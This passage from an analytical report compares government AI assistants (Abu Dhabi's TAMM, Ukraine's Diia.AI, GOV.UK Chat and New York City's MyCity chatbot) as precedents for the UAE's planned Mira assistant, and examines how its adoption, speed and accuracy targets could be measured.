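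TAMM is the closest precedent for Mira because it already combines many public bodies' services in one app and serves some of the same people. In October 2025, at the GITEX technology fair in Dubai, Abu Dhabi launched a version of TAMM with AutoGov, a feature that handles renewals and payments without users having to ask. AutoGov also books routine medical appointments, according to Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025). In an announcement the next day, the department called AutoGov "the world's first AI public servant".

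TAMM also has an AI assistant that people can talk to, which is more like Mira. The department says the assistant "can complete many services on the customer's behalf" but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't tell whether it issues permits or mostly pays bills.

The only permission the department describes for AutoGov is a set of preferences for customising the automation. Dubai Eye's *Abu Dhabi unveils world's first AI public servant* says AutoGov works "without user intervention". Both descriptions can be true if people choose their settings once and AutoGov then acts by itself. The department did not say whether AutoGov stays off until a person turns it on, whether it warns them before paying, or whether they can set a spending limit.

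These details matter more for some tasks than for others. If AutoGov books a check-up at a bad time, the patient can move it, but if it pays an electricity bill that is five times the usual amount because of a faulty meter, the customer has to get the money back. Renewing a car's registration is even harder to automate, because the owner of an older car has to take it for an inspection and normally has to settle any traffic fines first.

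The department reported no results in its announcements. It promised "error-free submissions" from a feature that scans documents but gave no error rate, and it didn't say how many people AutoGov would serve at first. The emirate's experience therefore shows that a UAE government was willing to let software act without a request, but not how often the software acts correctly.

Abu Dhabi announced mobile pods for people who want human help. In each pod, a live employee appears as a hologram and speaks Arabic or English. A phone call would be cheaper, but the pods give people a way to reach a human from a service that otherwise runs on a phone.

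TAMM has also started to overlap with the federal government's work. The October announcements included a partnership with the federal Ministry of Foreign Affairs on attestation, the official stamp that makes a document from one country valid in another. An Abu Dhabi resident with a foreign degree might eventually be able to get it attested through either TAMM or Mira, which would be convenient as long as both gave the same fee and requirements.

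### Ukraine's Diia.AI

Diia is Ukraine's app and website for official documents and services. Its AI assistant, Diia.AI, launched on the website in autumn 2025. It started with only one service, an income certificate, but the government presented it as the first national AI agent to deliver public services.

By July 2026 the website's assistant could also find information about sole traders' businesses and check people's insurance records, which count towards their pensions, according to InternetUA's *Голосовий помічник у Дія.AI* (2026). Both additions look up records, and issuing income certificates was still the only function on InternetUA's list that produced a new official document.

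A separate agent in Ukraine's Diia mobile app launched on 14 May 2026. At launch, it could produce a residence record for an adult or a child and pay a traffic fine. The digital ministry says 3 million people used it in the first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*. That is about one in eight of Diia's 24 million users. By June, the website's assistant had received 2 million messages from just over 350,000 people, an average of fewer than six each.

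The mobile agent probably grew so much faster because it appeared in an app that people already had on their phones. They also had a practical reason to use it, since drivers have to pay their fines. Mira won't have the first advantage if people must download a new app, though the government could advertise it to everyone with a UAE Pass account.

The ministry's figure of 3 million is a weaker result than it seems because it counts people rather than completed requests. EconoTimes doesn't break the figure down into records and fines. The ministry also didn't report how many requests failed, though it must have some data on quality because users can mark each spoken answer on the website as good or bad.

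Ukraine also chose easy tasks, which don't require an official to decide whether someone qualifies. A residence record copies information from a register, and a traffic fine already has a fixed amount and recipient. Diia users could pay traffic fines online before the AI agent existed, so the ministry was adding a conversational interface to an existing service.

It is not entirely clear how much the agent does alone. In August, the news site РБК-Україна reported in a headline that Diia's AI "will be able" to pay fines itself, which suggests that users of the version launched in May still had to complete the payment. The government's chief AI officer, Roman Kyslyi, called Diia.AI a personal agent in *Епоха AI-агентів*, a column for the same site that month. But he mostly described it answering questions and guiding people to the right service, as U-Ask does in the UAE.

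Since then the ministry has added services and worked on making Diia.AI easier to use. People can speak to it on the website, and voice support in the mobile app is due by the end of 2026. The ministry also wants Diia to suggest benefits that people may qualify for, based on facts such as whether they are students. InternetUA reported that the ministry plans to launch the first such service by the end of the year. Suggestions are a cautious first step towards proactive government, because people can ignore a wrong one.

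### The UK's GOV.UK Chat

The British government has published by far the best evidence on quality, but its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, does much less than Mira. It answers questions using guidance on GOV.UK, the government's main website, but can't access personal records or submit anything.

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, started with a prototype of GOV.UK Chat in 2023. Nearly 70% of users found it useful, but the tests also exposed problems with accuracy and safety, according to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). GDS then ran two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the government's app.

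The share of GOV.UK Chat's answers that were accurate rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS) in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Experts and automated tools judged the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government guidance. Many of the failures were answers that covered only part of the question. GDS attributes the improvement to its own data scientists and to better language models.

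The 90% accuracy figure leaves out questions that got no answer. GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies only to those answers, about 79% of suitable questions received a fully accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90), and roughly one in five did not, even though the assistant only had to explain published rules. Some of those questions got a partly correct answer, and refusing to answer is often safer than guessing.

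The satisfaction results are much less certain. GDS reports that 73% of surveyed app users found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied with it, but it analysed only 45 survey responses from the app pilot. The percentages match 33 and 29 people, and the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Respondents may also have liked the tool more or less than other pilot users did.

Other findings from the pilots could help Mira's developers. Some people phrased questions so vaguely that GOV.UK Chat couldn't answer with confidence, so GDS made it ask them to clarify. People made 508 attempts to trick it into giving a harmful or inappropriate answer, and its safeguards stopped all of them. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, which users accepted, although they were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster replies. Some wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records, and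 GDS is working on a way to transfer users to one.

GDS released GOV.UK Chat to all users of the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. The app had 563,000 registered users, and those who log in with the national login system can choose to turn the chat on, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The registered users make up less than 1% of the UK's population, and the number who use the chat must be smaller.

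That month the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people who can't afford tax advice, tried common tax questions on GOV.UK Chat. Some results were encouraging and others showed limitations, according to LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot*. LITRG also warned that answers based on official guidance can still be wrong or incomplete. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the chat as experimental.

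After about three years of work and careful testing, Britain's GOV.UK Chat can explain how to renew a passport but can't renew it for the user. The government plans to move the tool from giving answers to performing actions, according to Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations*. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic, whose models power GOV.UK Chat, announced that it would help build and pilot an agent for the website, starting with support for people looking for work. In March, GDS said it was still experimenting with agents.

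### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. It was part of MyCity, a website meant to bring all city services together. In early 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, found that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law.

The chatbot said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with government housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in New York City. It also said shops could refuse cash, which the city had banned in 2020, and failed to give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A shop owner who acted on these answers could have ended up in court, and the employees would have lost money.

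The city left the chatbot online. Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, said it needed real-world experience to improve, and the site carried a notice not to treat the chatbot's responses as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Officials improved some answers and seem to have narrowed the range of questions it accepted. In March 2025 they expanded it to cover general city services.

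At a council hearing in September 2024, New York City's technology chief, Matthew Fraser, said his office collected data on the accuracy of the MyCity chatbot's answers and the number of people served. He gave no figures, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). The comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, published some figures in December 2025 in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025).

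The auditors found that the chatbot sometimes gave different answers to the same question. It first said it had no information about business waste, then gave a detailed answer when asked again. It failed to help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered when the auditors changed the last words to "5 year old kid". Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. The auditors worried that this would be worst for people with learning disabilities or limited English, and many of Mira's users will write English as a second or third language.

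The technology office and the auditors disagreed about the chatbot's accuracy, largely because they used different totals. The office claimed more than 95%. The auditors found that the office had left some questions out of its total, and that including them would put accuracy in August 2025 between 84.8% and 92.7%. Neither calculation counted answers that the office had marked as having "room for improvement".

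The auditors and the office also disagreed about complaints. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 people rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback, while the office reported about 2.25% of all responses. The office probably divided the same 50 ratings by all the questions, which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure overstates dissatisfaction, because annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating. The true rate could be almost anywhere between the two.

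The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the project. In January 2026 he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving as he looked for ways to close a $12 billion budget gap, though it had cost only around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, nearly two years after journalists first reported its errors.

The city's wider problems with managing AI continued after it closed the chatbot. In August 2026 a state audit found that the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on how government should use AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*). In October the city proposed stricter rules that would require businesses to tell customers when they use an automated system, let customers speak to a person instead, and avoid sending them through the same steps repeatedly (Sundaram, 2026,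 *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Mira's users would benefit from the same rules.

New York's chatbot used an early generation of language models, and a current model would probably make far fewer of these mistakes. But the city was also slow to respond, which had little to do with the model. Officials knew about specific wrong answers within months of the launch and chose to warn users about them instead of suspending the service. A disclaimer would be even less useful for Mira, because it is meant to submit applications as well as give advice.

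### Is Mira the first?

Al Gergawi called Mira the first government assistant designed to work for all citizens and residents. TAG 91.1 shortened this to "first AI assistant" in its headline, which is wrong even within the UAE, because U-Ask came earlier.

Whether Al Gergawi's version of the claim is true depends on what an assistant has to do. If answering questions is enough, Mira is not the first, because U-Ask already does this for the UAE federal government and GOV.UK Chat does it for anyone with the British government's app. In September 2026 the United States launched America.gov, a chatbot built with Google that draws on more than 29,000 official sources. It covers benefits and eligibility but can't file applications yet, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026).

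If the assistant has to complete transactions, Diia.AI is the main counterexample. It was issuing income certificates across Ukraine more than a year before the UAE announced Mira. TAMM also completed transactions earlier, but only for one emirate. Al Gergawi could reply that Diia.AI handles only a few transactions and mainly serves citizens, whereas Mira is meant to offer every federal service in a country where most people are foreign nationals, a much wider scope than any of these other assistants has.

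The claim is therefore defensible only as a description of Mira's planned scope, and even then another country may launch first. Saudi Arabia says it will launch an AI assistant for citizens in the first quarter of 2027, according to *UAE Mira vs Saudi AI Assistant* (2026), a blog post by the software company iFynx. If it launches in January or February, it will be available before Mira, though it may offer fewer services.

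Ukraine, Abu Dhabi and the UAE's federal government have all claimed a world or national first since September 2025, and each claim is defensible under some definition. A later launch might be better for users, since Mira's team can learn from the others' mistakes.

### How quickly the four systems added transactions

Bin Taliah aims to have all federal services in Mira by the end of 2027, about ten months after its release. The table compares the pace this would require with the pace at which the four systems added services. The figure for Mira assumes that the federal government still has 1,633 services and that nearly all of them will still need to be added after the launch.

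| System | Period | Transactions added | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMM | October 2025 to November 2026 | About 100 services | About 8 |
| Diia.AI | Autumn 2025 to May 2026 | 4 | About 0.5 |
| GOV.UK Chat | May to August 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| MyCity chatbot | September 2023 to February 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| Mira (target) | March to December 2027 | Up to 1,633 | About 160 |

Mira would have to grow about 20 times as fast as TAMM and more than 300 times as fast as Diia.AI. The TAMM figure is rough because it comes from two rounded totals, more than 1,100 services at the 2025 launch and more than 1,200 in the total published with Bin Bishr's column. The comparison also favours TAMM because its totals count everything in the app, including private companies' services and those that people complete by filling in a form themselves.

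In other ways the comparison is unfair to Mira. TAMM had already added most of its services by October 2025, so its fastest growth was probably over. Britain and New York weren't trying to add transactions to their chatbots in these periods, so their zeros are little evidence of how fast they could have added them. The UAE is starting with services that are already digital, and its developers can use much better AI coding tools than were available when New York began. Its ministers also know the government will assess them on how quickly they adopt the technology.

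However, writing the software may not be the slowest part. New York City's MyCity project went far beyond the chatbot, and the city spent more than $100 million on it over about four years, using around 50 contractors. The New York City Comptroller found that only the childcare assistance part clearly improved things for users. People could apply for that assistance online from March 2023 and renew it from March 2024. For most other services, MyCity sent them to existing websites.

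Some of the obstacles were legal or organisational. The technology office had planned to let businesses schedule inspections through MyCity, but dropped the idea because other agencies would have had to change their policies. It also declined to add a basic check of whether families qualified for childcare assistance, arguing that state rules reserved that decision for social services. The auditors replied that a simple warning would have been legal. Without one, 46% of about 141,000 childcare applications were ineligible.

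The UAE's Cabinet can settle disputes between federal entities more easily than a city technology office can persuade other agencies, and it can change many of the rules itself. But someone still has to find each conflict, decide on a new rule and test the result. Even at 160 services a month, each service would get only a small share of the testing that GDS gave to a tool that just answers questions.

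Mira could plausibly link to the existing website for every service by the end of 2027, much as MyCity did for most of the city's services. It seems very unlikely to be able to complete every service by then.

If Mira added services at ten times TAMM's recent pace, it would have about 800 by the end of 2027, or roughly half the federal total. But people probably use a few services, such as residence permits and identity cards, far more than the rest. If the government added those first and made sure they worked, Mira could still handle most of the public's requests.

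## Measuring whether Mira meets its targets

The best-known goal of the UAE's AI programme is to move 50% of government to agentic AI. Which services move matters, because half of the federal government's services could account for nearly all of its transactions or almost none. Officials' percentage targets apply to the whole programme, including work the public never sees. For Mira itself, they have set only two dates, a first release in March 2027 and all services by the end of that year.

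### The four targets

Sheikh Mohammed announced the 50% target on 23 April 2026, in a statement published by Dubai Media Office. The other three targets are part of the agentic AI strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November, and Gulf News printed the official wording.

| Target | Announced | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI in 50% of government sectors, services and operations within two years | April 2026 | What to count, and how much of the work an agent must do |
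| At least 90% of agentic AI models and systems within secure government infrastructure | November 2026 | Whether a small trial counts as much as Mira |
| At least 50% less time to carry out operations and develop strategies | November 2026 | Whose time, and compared with which year |
| 90% better quality and accuracy of government outputs | November 2026 | What an output is, and how good outputs are now |

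The 50% target became easier to meet between April and November. Sheikh Mohammed first described AI that would execute tasks and make decisions autonomously, but the strategy refers to "models supported by Agentic AI". That wording arguably covers an official who uses an agent to draft letters, even though such work isn't autonomous.

The deadline is also slightly unclear. Two years from the announcement is 23 April 2028, but the UAE Government website gives the deadline as "by 2028", and in August officials still said "the coming two years", according to Al Bayan. April 2028 is the fairest reading because Sheikh Mohammed called the two years a "defined timeline". The official text in Gulf News gives no deadline for the other three targets, so applying April 2028 to them is an assumption.

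The infrastructure target counts each system equally, however many people use it, so Mira could be in the 10% allowed to run elsewhere even if it handled more personal data than all the other systems combined. What counts as running "within" government infrastructure is also unclear. FedAI will offer commercial models as well as open ones, Al Bayan reported, so an entity might use FedAI's gateway to reach a model in a company's data centre and count that system towards the 90%.

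### Half of what?

The 50% target covers internal work such as human resources, procurement, internal audit and building maintenance as well as public services, according to Al Bayan's report on a June workshop. Another part of the programme covers policymaking, forecasting and managing government performance, Al Bayan reported in August. The government could therefore get most of the way to 50% without changing much for someone renewing a residence permit.

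Even for public services alone, the result depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a government has 1,000 services and handles 100 million transactions a year. The busiest services are already largely automated, so each of their transactions takes an employee a minute on average. A transaction in one of the rarest services takes an hour.

| Services (invented figures) | Transactions a year | Staff time per transaction | Share of services | Share of transactions | Share of staff time |
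|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 busiest | 85 million | 1 minute | 10% | 85% | 25% |
| 400 in the middle | 13 million | 10 minutes | 40% | 13% | 39% |
| 500 least used | 2 million | 60 minutes | 50% | 2% | 36% |

Converting the 500 least used services would meet a 50% target by count but change only 2% of transactions. Converting the 100 busiest would fall far short of that target, even though it would change 85% of transactions. Measuring by staff time gives a third result, because the rarely used services take up more than a third of it. A government that wanted to free employees for other work might have good reason to start with those services.

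There is some evidence that officials don't plan to pick the least used services. In June, the criteria they discussed for choosing priorities included yearly transactions and the number of people who benefit. The criteria also included readiness, such as clear procedures and up-to-date data, which could favour easy services over important ones.

Merging services can change the percentage too. If the government had converted 450 of its 1,000 services, it would be at 45%. If it then merged 110 of the unconverted services into ten, the total would fall to 900 and the percentage would rise to 50% without any new use of agents, though the mergers might be very useful to the public.

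Each entity will also help decide which of its systems count as agentic. In August, 43 federal entities received a common rulebook and a guide with shared definitions, 24.ae reported. Officials then presented criteria that entities will use to assess their own systems. Because the government is judging ministers on how fast they adopt the technology, an entity with a borderline system has a reason to classify it as agentic. An easy remedy would be to have a different entity recheck a sample of these classifications.

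The 50% target is also hard to reconcile with Mira's schedule. If every federal service is in Mira by the end of 2027, the public will be able to reach all of them through an agent four months before the government's deadline for converting half. Either a service in Mira doesn't automatically count as converted, or the services part of the target is much less ambitious than it sounds.

### What a 90% improvement in quality would mean

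Suppose officials currently get 95% of permits right. "Improve accuracy by 90%" could then mean at least three things:

| Reading | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply accuracy by 1.9 | 180.5% | Impossible |
| Reach 90% accuracy | 90% | Worse than today |
| Remove 90% of errors | 99.5% | None, but very demanding |

Only the last makes sense as a goal for routine transactions, and the Cabinet may have meant it. But it doesn't work for outputs like a housing strategy, whose errors are hard to count. The government would need a separate way to score such documents, perhaps with outside experts who don't know whether an agent helped write them.

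A baseline would have to come from before the agents were introduced. Reviewers could take a random sample of permit decisions from 2025, including refusals, and check each against the law and the applicant's records. They would later check a new sample in the same way, with a similar mix of easy and hard cases. Otherwise, accuracy could appear to rise because the hard cases were being handled elsewhere.

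The samples would also need to be large. If reviewers found five errors in 1,000 new permits, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 1.2%. If the old rate was 5%, the reduction would be between 76% and 96%. Reviewers could therefore confirm a big improvement with a sample of 1,000, but not a reduction of at least 90%.

The government may already have part of a baseline. In the first phase of the programme it listed and assessed its services, operations and tasks, and a ministerial council discussed the results in September, according to Al Bayan. The newspaper's report gives no totals or error rates. A list would at least show what the 50% is a percentage of. Measuring error rates is more urgent, because officials can't easily measure the old way of working after they have replaced it.

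### Better measures for Mira

Two academics proposed measures in Al Bayan on the day of the launch. Bakhit would judge Mira by the time it saves, the number of steps it removes and the share of transactions it completes on the first attempt. Al Hammouri warned against looking only at the number of transactions. He would count the hours people save and the procedures the government abolishes, and ask users whether they trust Mira and are satisfied with it.

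Bin Taliah takes a similar view. Emarat Al Youm reported that in August he told officials to judge an assistant by whether it completes the service, not by how many messages it exchanges with the user. This is encouraging, because message counts are easy to collect but would make a confusing assistant look popular.

First-attempt completion is the most useful of these measures, provided "complete" means that the user got the correct official result without a repeat request, a correction or an in-person visit. Under a looser definition, a passport sent to an old address would count as a success. The table adds four measures to the academics' lists.

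| Measure | How to collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Time users from the first message to the official result | It may leave out failed requests |
| Steps removed | Compare each procedure before and after | A removed step may have protected someone |
| First-attempt completion | Follow every request to its result | People who give up early may drop out of the total |
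| Trust and satisfaction | Survey a random sample, including people who gave up | People can be happy with a wrong answer |
| Correct outcomes | Recheck a random sample, including cases where Mira said a person didn't qualify | Reviewers miss some errors |
| Results by language and user group | Report workers, employers, older people and each main language separately | Small groups produce uncertain figures |
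| Reversals on appeal | Publish the number of refusals, appeals and reversals | Few people may know how to appeal |
| Use of other channels | Check whether users phone or visit about the same matter within 30 days | Visits also fall if service centres close |

Appeal figures need careful interpretation because they leave out people who were wrongly refused but never appealed. Suppose an authority refuses 10,000 applications, 100 people appeal and 40 win. Officials could accurately report that they reversed 0.4% of refusals, and critics that 40% of appeals succeeded, but neither figure shows how many of the other 9,900 refusals were wrong. If reviewers checked 500 of those at random and found 25 mistakes, the authority would have wrongly refused roughly 500 more people.

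Figures on other channels will be most useful while counters stay open. Once they close, the government could record a successful digital transaction when a user gives up on Mira and pays a typing centre to make the request.

### Why speed alone misleads

Officials have mostly advertised Mira and related services by their speed. For example, *Agentic AI cuts UAE industrial service processing to five minutes*, in Technical Review Middle East, reports that the Ministry of Industry cut its processing time from five days to five minutes. But an average that leaves out people whose requests fail can make a poor service look excellent, because those people also spend time correcting their requests.

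In this invented comparison, 1,000 people make the same request through an old website and through two versions of Mira. Correcting a failed request takes the user three hours of phone calls, visits and new forms.

| | Old website | Mira, 90% reliable | Mira, 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make the request | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Failed requests | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Total time making requests | 20,000 minutes | 5,000 minutes | 5,000 minutes |
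| Total time correcting failures | 3,600 minutes | 18,000 minutes | 1,800 minutes |
| Average per person | 23.6 minutes | 23.0 minutes | 6.8 minutes |

Both versions of Mira cut the time for making a request by 75%. When the time spent on corrections is included, the less reliable version saves about 3% and the more reliable one 71%. Mira would have to get about 96% of these requests right to halve the total time, as the Cabinet wants for government operations.

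The averages also don't show how unevenly the lost time is spread. With the less reliable version, 900 people finish in five minutes and would probably recommend Mira to a friend. The other 100 lose more than three hours each, and some might also pay a fine or miss a flight.

The same calculation applies to the official forecast that Mira will cut the time to renew a passport from five minutes to two. If a failed renewal took three hours to fix, one extra failure in every 60 renewals would cancel out the three minutes saved on each.

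The Cabinet's target of 50% less time also doesn't specify whether it applies to the average or the typical case. Suppose nine simple applications take a day each and a complicated one takes 31 days, for an average of four days. If agents make only the simple ones instant, the typical wait falls to zero, but the average falls to 3.1 days, or by 22.5%. The government could report either figure. For strategies, halving the time may not be desirable if ministries do it by consulting fewer people.

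### A checklist for three dates

The table restates the official promises as tests that journalists, researchers or users could apply. The dates for Mira come from Saseendran's account of bin Taliah's remarks.

| Date | What should exist | What would confirm it | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | Mira is open to the public, with services in residency, identity documents, passport renewal, education and health | Ordinary users get official results, such as a renewed permit, and the government publishes a list of services and languages | Mira is open only to invited testers, one of the five areas is missing, or Mira only answers questions and gives links |
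| 31 December 2027 | All federal services are available through Mira | A full list shows whether Mira explains, looks up or completes each service, and outside testers try a random sample | Services are missing, or the total includes services for which Mira only opens a website |
| 23 April 2028 | Agentic AI is in use in half of government sectors, services and operations, and the other three targets are met | The government publishes what it counted, the results before and after, and where each system runs | The share is below 50% by the government's own definition, or time and quality have improved by less than promised |

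Mira could meet its March target with very few services, since bin Taliah said only that it would "begin rolling out" then. A release in early April would technically miss the target but would hardly matter to users. It would be more worrying if Mira launched on time and still couldn't complete a transaction by the summer.

The December test is the hardest for Mira. Testers could try a random sample of the 1,633 services rather than all of them. If Mira completed 80 out of 100, the share it could complete overall would probably be between about 70% and 87%, which is precise enough to tell whether "all services" was close to the truth. They should also test the 20 busiest services separately.

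In April 2028, the most likely outcome may be that the government announces it has passed 50% without publishing the list behind that figure. Outsiders should treat such a claim as unconfirmed, not as evidence that the target was missed.

An earlier deadline gives some reason to expect this. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs gave each federal entity 90 days to launch one agentic service or operation, and that period ended on about 8 September 2026. The last of the ministry's three stages was to prepare an implementation plan, so a team could finish all three without launching anything. On 9 September, the ministerial council reviewed projects that entities would launch in the "coming phase". The official report of the meeting didn't include the number of entities that had met the deadline.

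### Who will check

The government has announced several kinds of internal monitoring. It plans to expand agentic AI in phases, based on "continuous performance and impact assessment", and the ministerial council reviews progress. But the announcements of the April framework and the November strategy mention neither an independent audit nor regular public reports.

The UAE Accountability Authority, which audits the performance and spending of federal entities, could still review Mira without the Cabinet announcing it in advance. Its findings would help the public only if they were published.

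In April, Sheikh Mohammed said that AI would itself "evaluate results" and make improvements in real time. Software is well suited to spotting a sudden rise in rejected applications, but it shouldn't be the only check on its own accuracy, because a model may repeat its mistakes when it reviews its own output.

A quarterly table would cost little compared with the programme itself. For each service, it could show how many requests people made, how many were completed correctly on the first attempt, how many were later corrected by officials, and how many produced no result. The government should publish the counts as well as the percentages, so that outsiders can see what it left out.
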